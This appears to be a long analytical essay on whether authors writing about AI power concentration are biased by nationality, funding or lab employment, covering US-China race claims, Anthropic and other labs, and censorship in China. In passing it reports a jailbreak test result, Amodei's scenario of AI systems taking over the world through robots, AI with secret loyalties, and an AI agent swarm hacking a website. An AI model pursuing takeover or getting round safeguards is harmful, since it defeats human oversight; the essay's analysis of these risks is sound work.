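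Meta, which funds the American Edge Project, builds datacentres, so it gains if voters see opposition to them as foreign propaganda. Kelly may be right that the propaganda exists, but this wouldn't make Sanders wrong, since a government can promote true claims as well as false ones. Talking to Chinese experts isn't naive in itself, either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also responded to the panel, warning against letting any other country set the standard for AI, but at about the same time he was reportedly preparing to lead possible talks with China on AI.

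Anthropic also criticises Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can strip out any safeguards. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic gains if customers avoid these models, which compete with its own. A company that saves money by using one has the opposite interest and little incentive to look for problems with it. Financial interests could therefore influence the views of those accused of naivety as well as those accused of hawkishness.

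### How the critics answer

Most prominent critics of the race don't deny that the Chinese government uses AI for repression. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, replied to Anthropic in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He agrees that AI surveillance is a serious concern and has often covered it in the newsletter. The AI Now Institute also calls China's record of surveillance well documented, but points out that China has data-protection rules and has taken antitrust action against its own technology companies.

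Ding disputes what Anthropic infers from this record. Anthropic argues that a military could put a new AI capability into use within weeks, but Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests this takes far longer. Electricity, for example, took decades to change how armies worked, and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

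The main weakness of Ding's article, as a reader's comment under it points out, is that he gives little weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's makers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A software company is much easier to change than an army, but the example suggests that history may be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. Ding has built much of his reputation on arguing that technology spreads slowly, so he has an interest of his own here, though not a financial one of the same size.

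Ding also expected more debate about such an influential paper. He suggests that there was little because many of those best able to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to, including several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy. If he is right, Anthropic has hired some of the paper's potential critics, and others are censoring themselves to keep their chances of a job there. Ding doesn't name anyone who kept quiet, so his explanation remains a plausible guess.

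He points out that American companies can change the Chinese models they download. The search company Perplexity once offered a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Such retraining addresses the worry that users will absorb Beijing's views, but not Anthropic's worry about misuse, because people who can retrain a model to remove its censorship can also remove its safeguards.

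Triolo is more open to the charge of naivety than Ding. He wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models had "little or no links to China's military". A year later, Anthropic described the military's purchases of commercial AI, including systems based on DeepSeek's models. Both claims could be true, since DeepSeek publishes its models and an army can use them without the company's help. But if the concern is what the Chinese state could do with AI, it hardly matters whether the company cooperated.

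### Is China racing to build general AI?

Much of this dispute depends on two factual questions, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the other. The first is whether China's government is trying to reach AGI before the United States.

China's official plans suggest that it isn't focused on building AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The strategy concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention exploring ways to develop general AI, but the Chinese term also means "general-purpose" AI and sounds less dramatic than the English one.

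China's actions mostly fit its plans. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require, according to Transformer. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. He thinks Chinese developers are competing in other ways, such as making AI cheaper and building it into physical products.

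Other evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build it. Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead, so their lead may be small. China's lack of a central project is weak evidence that it isn't racing, because the US government doesn't have one either and American companies clearly are racing.

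A shortage of chips could make China look less ambitious than it is. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips might well write the same plans. If so, China's priorities could change once it had enough chips.

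The most recent assessment is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), in which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. Their assessment is not fully independent of Transformer's, because they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article. They also cite Triolo. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

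Even some supporters of tough chip controls accept the main finding. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence and plan to follow the United States by a year or two while using AI more widely. Anthropic warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, although it uses the word elsewhere in the same paper. It also cites the AI+ Initiative as evidence that AI adoption is a high priority for Beijing.

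The evidence supports the charge of hawkishness against anyone who presents a Chinese state race to AGI as an established fact. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. The evidence since then gives little reason to think that China had such a programme. The charge is harder to support against Aschenbrenner, because he predicted that the CCP would wake up to AGI and didn't claim that it already had. His prediction could still turn out to be right.

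It could even come true because people believed it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that America's new AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is one person's report, but it illustrates why part of the hawkishness charge would apply even to a sincere author.

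### What would China's government do with it?

The second question is how the CCP would use very capable AI. Hawks and critics largely agree about repression at home. The government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and nobody in this dispute gives a good reason to think it would stop when the tools improved. It would be naive to deny this, and neither Ding nor the AI Now Institute does.

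They disagree more about the rest of the world. Anthropic argues that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent, and that a Chinese lead would make this much worse. Ding replies that a technology doesn't determine how a country is governed. He cites research by Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear that Chinese internet technology will spread authoritarianism with the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. Because the internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran, Yoo and Mueller doubt that a Chinese version would make free countries repressive. This is a good argument about countries with strong institutions, but it is less reassuring about governments that already want to repress people and lack the means.

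The evidence on conquest is even weaker. China's military purchases show that it wants a stronger army, as most large countries do, but they reveal little about what it would do with an overwhelming advantage. Both camps have to rely on forecasts for that.

Evidence about the CCP's intentions also doesn't settle where the party belongs in a ranking of actors likely to concentrate power with AI. A reader who accepts everything Anthropic says about Xinjiang would still need to judge how likely the CCP is to get the most powerful systems first. Rendall and colleagues argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also give power to dictators at home.

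## The charge that lab-funded researchers exempt the labs

An American monopoly on superintelligence would probably begin inside an AI lab, so whatever readers think of the Chinese Communist Party, they still have to decide how much to worry about the labs. Many people who write about that question get money from the labs or the labs' investors. Critics accuse them of *self-exemption*, which means leaving one's own employer, funder or country off the list of likely power concentrators, or ranking it too low.

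Some critics accuse lab-funded researchers of understating the risk that any of the labs will concentrate power. Others accuse them of treating one lab, usually Anthropic, as the safe exception. These accusations differ because a researcher who wanted to protect the whole industry would play down the risk from every lab, while one who wanted to protect Anthropic might still warn about OpenAI.

### Employees, grantees and hopeful applicants

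Lab employees have the closest tie to a lab, since they get a salary and usually shares. Grantees of donors who own part of a lab have a looser tie, which can affect their work only if the donor cares what happens to the lab and the grantee knows or guesses this. Researchers who hope for a job at a lab aren't lab-funded, since they get nothing from it yet, but criticising it could still seriously hurt their prospects. Jeffrey Ding suspects that such hopes partly explain why so few experts criticised Anthropic's paper on China.

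Readers can usually find out who employs an author, but it is harder to find out which shares the author's donors own, and authors don't disclose which jobs they hope to get. Any effect of those hopes would also be hard to see, because it would mostly consist of articles that people decided not to write.

### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has ties to the largest funder of AI safety work and to both leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced his move to the foreign-policy think tank and wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its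 funding decisions, especially given his marriage. Adam Scholl, a commenter, replied that the conflict of interest seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy.

Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025. According to his profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

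Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also have a financial tie to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Tuna, his wife, has said that they moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They therefore won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but their grantees might receive more, because the nonprofit will have more money to give away.

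Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor to AI safety, led the same funding round. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on making it safe, and he thinks Anthropic would have found the money without him. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest and so missed a large gain. One of his reasons was that owning shares might bias what he thought and said about the company.

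Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the idea that it serves one lab. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he says in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. OpenAI doesn't seem to treat Coefficient's grantees as working for Anthropic. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach, although Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November.

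Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Another possible reason is that Coefficient doubts that campaigning for a pause works. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article that gets some of Coefficient's totals wrong, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced grants, but also found no safeguards against such influence.

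### What Anthropic's staff might fund

The ties may soon become much stronger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges would be worth about $38 billion if the company went public at its valuation of $380 billion. By comparison, Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total. By September, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

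Transformer expects much of this money to go to nonprofits whose work suits Anthropic, such as those that test models or draft moderate policies, and very little to groups that want AI development to stop. This could bias the field without any donor pressuring anyone, just as companies can bias a science by choosing which honest researchers to fund. Anthropic's own policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

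The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on what AI companies are worth. Suppose a nonprofit gets half of its $10 million budget from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. If it published a finding that halved the share price, and those donors cut their gifts in proportion, it would lose $2.5 million. Its staff would therefore have a financial reason not to publish the finding, even if they didn't like Anthropic.

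Some nonprofits have tried to avoid the problem. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from labs, and the Center for AI Safety has no published policy on donations from lab employees.

This is still mostly a forecast. Pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic's employees may disagree about where to give. Transformer's article is a small example of a grantee criticising a system that includes its funder, Coefficient.

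### Amodei's fourth place

Amodei ranks AI companies below non-democratic countries with large datacentres because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. This order is easy to defend on two of his three criteria, political power and a history of repression, since a government that seized a datacentre would already have police and an army. Labs are ahead only on the third criterion, access to AI.

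But his reason fits badly with the part of the same essay about AI that acts on its own. Amodei imagines 50 million AI geniuses in a datacentre and thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. They would have no legitimacy or army either. He answers the objection that they also lack bodies by saying that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or build new robots, and that people already do many things for someone they have never met. A company that controlled the same AI could do all of this too, and it would start with money, offices and lawyers. It's hard to see why lacking a state's infrastructure would stop the company if it wouldn't stop the AI.

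Amodei could reply that a company has weaknesses that a rogue AI doesn't. Prosecutors can put executives in prison, and employees who notice a plot can report it. Forethought's scenario of secret loyalties counters this, because it needs no human accomplices. Amodei could also reply that hardly any chief executive would try such a thing. He may be right, but he would be judging himself and a few people he knows, and running a lab could easily distort his judgement.

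Amodei's essay gives less support to the charge that he treats Anthropic as an exception. He writes about AI companies in general and thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be able to control them. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He describes the danger in such detail that he probably didn't want readers to overlook it.

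The gap in his argument is better evidence that he is exempting his own company than the fourth-place ranking is, since university researchers gave a similar order in 2019, before Anthropic existed. It still isn't strong evidence, because a 20,000-word essay can contain an inconsistency for many reasons, and this one might disappear if he explained why he thinks a rogue AI could seize power more easily than a rogue company could.

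The belief that one lab is the exception is easier to find in accounts of how employees justify their work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (reprinted in Revkin 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has noticed the same belief at every leading American lab, though at most one lab can be right to think that it alone would use the technology morally.

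### Lab-funded authors who name the labs

Forethought's report names the heads of labs as possible coup leaders, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the charge that lab-funded researchers go easy on the labs. Two of its authors did most of the work at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded and Moskovitz funded.

This is weaker evidence against the charge that lab-funded researchers exempt one particular lab. Forethought's argument applies to Anthropic's chief executive as much as to any other lab's, but the report doesn't compare the labs, so an author who privately trusted Anthropic and feared OpenAI could have written it.

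SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, does compare them. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. It has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, even though Tallinn has invested in the company. But Anthropic has consistently come first among the companies it rates. Anthropic may deserve this, or SaferAI may measure the things Anthropic is good at. Either way, the scores don't measure how likely a company is to concentrate power, since one with careful safety practices can still be in a good position to seize it.

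### Do the warnings cost the labs anything?

Readers often give extra weight to a *statement against interest*, a claim that goes against its author's interests. When the head of an AI lab says that AI labs are dangerous, it sounds like such a statement. In February 2026, Amodei told an interviewer that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He also said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry.

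David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, made the opposite claim in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was scaring people so that governments would adopt rules that established companies could afford and startups couldn't. If he was right, the warnings serve Anthropic's interests, and it deserves no extra credit for candour. Sacks had an interest too, because he is a venture capitalist and investors in startups generally gain from lighter rules.

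In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, which backs candidates who want lighter rules, planned to spend $125 million that year. Anthropic would fund pro-regulation candidates whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted to burden its competitors, so the donation doesn't show which motive it had.

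The details of the rules a company supports are more informative. If a law required $10 million of safety testing a year, a lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the tests, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend half. If the law exempted small companies, the startup would pay nothing and the lab would be at a slight disadvantage. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for rules that apply to everyone, but much less so for rules that apply only to the largest developers.

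Whether a warning benefits the company that gives it also depends on what the warning is about. Fear of terrorists misusing AI could lead to a licensing system, which a large company can handle better than a small one. Fear that the head of a lab will seize power leads to audits of the largest labs and limits on what their leaders can do, and it is hard to see how Anthropic would gain from those. A company following the strategy Sacks described would talk a lot about terrorists and foreign governments and less about itself. Amodei's essay partly fits this pattern, since AI companies come last on his list, but a company following that strategy would have had no reason to include them.

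Even so, his warnings don't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its valuation rose quickly in the months after the essay, though nobody knows what it would have been otherwise. Saying that a product might be powerful enough to take over a country can also attract investors to the company that makes it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

People who criticise a lab may also have financial ties to its competitors. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plans. Among other things, it wanted to know whether Musk, who owns the rival lab xAI, was backing them. Two of the groups, Encode and The Midas Project, said he did not fund them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas by pointing out that Encode had supported Musk's side in court.

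OpenAI's question was reasonable, since money from a competitor is as suspect as money from a lab. Nonprofits that criticise OpenAI while taking money from Moskovitz or Tallinn are open to the same suspicion, because both men invested in Anthropic. The charge is harder to make against people who criticise all the labs, because no lab gains much when the public distrusts the whole industry.

A small nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenas has to spend time and pay legal fees even if it has nothing to hide, so other critics of the company may have decided to keep quiet. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Although he spoke up, his remark suggests that he thought employees had a reason to censor themselves.

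### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* points out that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic had refused to do.

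A month earlier, Amodei had called domestic mass surveillance a bright red line and urged great caution about fully autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether he meant what he wrote about democracies, which he ranks second among those likely to concentrate power with AI. Anthropic lost a powerful customer by refusing, so his warning that governments like the American one could turn AI on their own citizens looks like it went against the company's interest. The loss may have been smaller than it seems, because a company known for caution can win other customers and recruits by standing up to a government.

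The dispute is much weaker evidence on whether he places AI companies too low. It somewhat supports his view that companies are weaker than states, since the US government could punish Anthropic and turn to its competitors within days. But a private company was trying to decide what an elected government could do with a new technology, and a critic could see that as an early example of corporate power even if they agreed with Anthropic about surveillance. If one lab had been far ahead of the rest, the Pentagon would have had nobody else to turn to, and the refusal would have constrained it much more.

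### What people said after they left

If salaries had been changing what lab employees believed, some employees should change their minds after leaving. The resignations of 2026 don't show such a change.

Coxon did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In his resignation statement he accused both of "gambling with our lives". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, notes that he had never spoken publicly about his fears before. His fears were the reason he resigned, so he must have had them while still employed, but he became willing to publish them only when he left.

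He also had unusually little to gain. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the race would force it to. He also thought that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped justify going faster.

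Coxon's statement describes self-censorship firsthand. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, while he heard the same people express fear in private. But two of his former colleagues then spoke publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, according to Fortune (2026), so signing can't have been very risky for their staff.

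Anthropic's employees can evidently say that its technology might kill everyone, a warning the company's founders have made themselves. They may find it harder to say that its leaders might seize power, because that would mean accusing their own bosses. Hubinger added that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan for making superintelligence safe, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This is candid about the danger but generous to the people in charge. Coxon came closer to discussing power when he wrote that a private company should not be launching such a gamble at all.

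Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation drew public attention, is another person whose views came before the job. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building. He adds that Hubinger took up the subject nearly ten years ago, before language models were making anyone rich, so Hubinger's concern can't have come from the job.

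Benton's main complaint, which bears on power concentration, is that an AI company could make a sudden leap in capability without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose more and to submit to independent assessments. He was about to join METR, which carries out such assessments, so his proposal suits his new employer, although he may have chosen METR because he already held this view.

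These cases are a poor test of whether labs change what people believe, because anyone whose job had made them more comfortable with their employer would have had little reason to resign in protest. People who leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a new baby, would be a better test. A researcher could compare what they wrote about the labs before joining, while working there and a few years after selling their shares.

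### Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded employees to quit. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he stopped when ChatGPT came out. He was a university professor before and after, so a change of employer doesn't explain his change of mind. His account suggests that attachment to their work can bias researchers, including academics, as much as a salary can.

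Bengio could benefit from the departures he calls for, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany recently committed more than $200 million to it. He acknowledges that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders do, but he thinks this doesn't justify staying because their safety work isn't slowing the race.

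If many people take his advice, the labs will look more complacent even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 500 of whom think its leaders could become dangerously powerful, and 200 of those 500 leave. Of the remaining 800, 300 would hold that view, or 37.5%. When the lab's employees later ranked who was likely to concentrate power, they would probably place the labs lower, and fewer people would be there to notice if a chief executive tried to give an AI system a secret loyalty.

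## What nationality and political limits do to authors outside the United States

An employee can resign from an AI lab and then say what they think of it, but very few authors ever change nationality. A government, unlike an employer, can also delete what an author writes or decide which subjects a journal may cover. Nationality might therefore affect whom authors rank as likely to concentrate power at least as much as salary does, and the effect would be harder to detect.

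*Home-country exemption* is self-exemption applied to the author's own government or their country's companies. It is hard to tell when an author has ranked these too low, because some governments are more likely than others to concentrate power with AI. An American who ranks the Chinese government above the US government may be exempting the United States or may be right.

Authors from a third country can provide a rough baseline. Suppose Americans score the danger from the Chinese government at 8 out of 10 and the danger from their own at 5, while Brazilians score them at 8 and 6. The Americans' gap is one point wider, which may be due to home-country exemption but could also come from something reassuring they know about their own courts. A proper test would give everyone the same facts.

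The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers allows a crude version of this comparison. Researchers who had studied in Europe trusted the US government more than the Chinese government by 0.62 points out of 3. Relative to that gap, American-trained researchers were 0.32 points more favourable to the US government, and Chinese-trained researchers were 0.92 points more favourable to the Chinese government. Americans seem to favour their own government too, but less than the Chinese do. However, the samples are small, and Europeans aren't a neutral baseline because most of their governments are American allies.

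### What authors in China can publish

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the main rules for Chinese books and journals in its *Administrative Regulation on Publishing (Revised in 2024)* (2024). The regulation allows citizens to express opinions on national affairs but bans ten kinds of content, including anything that harms "national honour and interests" or undermines social stability. Publishers need approval from provincial officials before they cover major topics involving national security or social stability. The banned categories have hardly changed since the State Council's *Regulations on Publication Administration* (2001).

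A book arguing that the Communist Party could use AI to make itself impossible to remove from power would probably break several of these rules. The rules are vague enough that a cautious editor would turn the book down even if no official banned it.

Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, became a leading critic of commercial facial recognition and gave an interview on the subject in December 2020, according to China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan*. In May 2022 censors deleted her post about mass surveillance during the pandemic from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reports that she posted again two days later. That September, a month before a party congress, her account went blank. Chen, writing in the South China Morning Post, could not establish how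 or why. Radio Free Asia was funded by the US government and the South China Morning Post belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, so these reports come from outlets with very different backers.

In July 2024 China's government proposed a state-run digital ID for logging in to websites and apps. Lao, who by then had 800,000 followers, wrote that it could turn internet access into "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy". Her post disappeared, and Weibo muted her for 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*. ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), written with the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, reports that Weibo also blocked searches for the ID and permanently suspended a philosophy professor who had criticised it.

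Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University, argued that state agencies may protect personal data worse than companies do, and that people have fewer ways to refuse the agencies. *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*, published by the newsletter The East is Read, says the Chinese original disappeared, "likely due to censorship", while the newsletter was still editing its translated extracts.

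These scholars were writing about surveillance and data, which are less sensitive subjects than a seizure of power with AI would be. AI also now helps enforce the limits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about President Xi Jinping's reference to "immortality". The message vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

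Authors in China have much more freedom to discuss AI in general. Drinhausen writes in *Academic Freedom* that scholars there still debate a wide range of issues, and that China often gives researchers more freedom than other countries do in fields where it wants scientific progress. Authors in China can also say publicly that AI might escape human control. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did so, and linked AI safety to humanity's long-term survival, in a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator.

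### Official lists of AI risks

The clearest example of a Chinese text exempting its own country is *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI standards. Its long list of risks includes AI that tries to "seize control from humans". It also blames "certain countries" for disrupting the supply of chips and warns that AI could be used to interfere in other countries' affairs. But the list omits governments using AI against their own people. The framework mentions government staff mainly as people who might leak secrets by typing them into an AI service.

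Few governments would name themselves as a danger in an official document, so this omission reveals little about what the experts who worked on it believe. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version, which drew on researchers from laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. That version calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" over AI in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer note that if AI escaped human control, it would also escape the party's control. A Chinese expert can therefore safely recommend a way to shut AI down, but it would be much riskier to ask whether the people who control the AI are dangerous.

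### What silence about Beijing means

The riskier it is for experts to publish fears about their government's use of AI, the less a reader can infer from their silence. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of Chinese experts who have this fear would publish it, compared with 40% of American experts who have it, and that nobody without the fear would publish it. A reader who thinks a particular expert is as likely as not to have the fear, and then finds nothing by them on the subject, should lower that estimate from 50% to only 49.5% if the expert is Chinese, but to 37.5% if the expert is American.

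Criticism published despite political limits is better evidence of what its author believes. Lao had already had posts deleted when she criticized the digital ID, so she very probably meant what she wrote.

A Chinese author's claims about American companies can be true despite political limits, and readers can check them as they would any others. TC260 complains about export restrictions, and the United States does restrict chip exports. TC260 also calls such disruption malicious, a judgement about motives that readers needn't accept. Readers still need another author to learn about the Chinese government, even if every claim about American companies is true.

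Moving abroad doesn't always remove political pressure. Times Higher Education's *China's campus repression being 'partially replicated' in UK* (2025) covers a UK-China Transparency report that found Chinese students and academics at British universities face surveillance and harassment. Foreign scholars can be affected too. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* describes a March 2025 survey of 362 scholars in Japan who study China, in which 21.8% had encountered censorship and 43.2% considered political sensitivity when advising graduate students.

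### A survey of Chinese students

An anonymous survey can pick up opinions that people wouldn't publish. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, three months before the dispute over the digital ID. When the students ranked the risks of AI, surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common first choice (26.6%) and had the highest total score.

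This suggests that concern about surveillance is fairly common at the universities where Lao and Zhao teach. It doesn't show that students fear the Chinese government in particular, because the question didn't specify who would be watching. A student worried about shopping apps would have given the same answer as one worried about the police. That ambiguity may have made the answer safe to give.

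By contrast, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Fear could have inflated this figure, since students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that this question had political implications. But American polls have found similarly strong support for regulation, so the students may well have been sincere. Someone can also want the government to regulate companies and still worry about what the government itself does.

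Students at China's two most prestigious universities are not typical of the country, nor are they AI experts. The survey is also more than two years old, and it included no question about who might use AI to seize power.

### European authors

European authors can usually criticise their own governments without losing their accounts, but they have other reasons to focus on American companies. *EuroStack* describes Europe's dependence on foreign technology. This dependence gives European companies, and the people they fund, an interest in making American suppliers sound dangerous, because fear of those suppliers could lead to subsidies and contracts for local ones.

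The same dependence gives Europeans knowledge that many Americans lack. An official whose ministry keeps its records on an American cloud service can find out what it would cost to leave, and what happens when the provider changes its terms. Paul Triolo's article in The Cairo Review describes how American export controls in chipmaking drew in the Netherlands and Japan against their will. He also expects the US government to keep control over where advanced AI chips go worldwide. A Dutch author who worries about American power may be describing something that has already happened to Dutch companies.

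Readers can partly tell from an author's recommendations whether a concern comes from interest or knowledge. An author who mainly fears dependence should also worry about a European company with as much power over its customers. If the author wants to subsidise such a company and proposes no limits on its power, commercial or national interest is a more likely explanation for the concern.

*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) focuses on the Chinese state. Weber works at the German Council on Foreign Relations and is a former fellow of the Open Technology Fund, which the US government funds. His article appeared in a journal of the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds. His criticism of China suits those funders, though they may have supported him because he already studied the subject. American technology companies also fund academics, which could make European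 authors less critical of those companies.

China also has influence, because European universities rely on it for tuition fees, research money and business partnerships. China specialists told Lingua Sinica that such pressures can lead scholars to avoid sensitive topics. A European author who says little about the Chinese government may therefore be naive about China, worried about access to the country, or more interested in another subject, such as cloud computing.

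### Authors from the Global South

Authors in Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia often depend on American cloud services and models too, but many live in countries with no large technology company that could replace the American suppliers. So they probably have less commercial interest than Europeans in attacking American companies, though they may know just as well what dependence is like. Some also know about Chinese suppliers first-hand because their governments buy Chinese surveillance equipment.

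Authors outside the United States vary widely in how freely they can publish. The Academic Freedom Index (2026), which draws on assessments by 2,357 scholars, places Chile in the top 10% of countries and Kenya in the top 20%. India is in the bottom 20%, and Egypt and Rwanda are in the bottom 10% with China. An Egyptian author who names American companies as likely to concentrate power, but not the Egyptian government, may be under much the same pressure as an author in Beijing. If a Chilean author leaves out Chile's government, the omission is more likely to reflect what they think.

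Authors in poorer countries may also have a different danger in mind. Corvino and Li mention observers who see Western warnings of AI catastrophe as a rich-country preoccupation, or even as an attempt to hold back poorer countries. To someone with that view, the main danger is that a few companies and governments will decide who gets to use AI, and a coup in Washington may seem remote.

Grants from American foundations and companies could make these authors more or less willing to criticize American companies. A foundation that opposes corporate power would welcome such criticism, but a company that provides free computing would not. The surveys of AI experts included too few people from these countries to show which effect is stronger.

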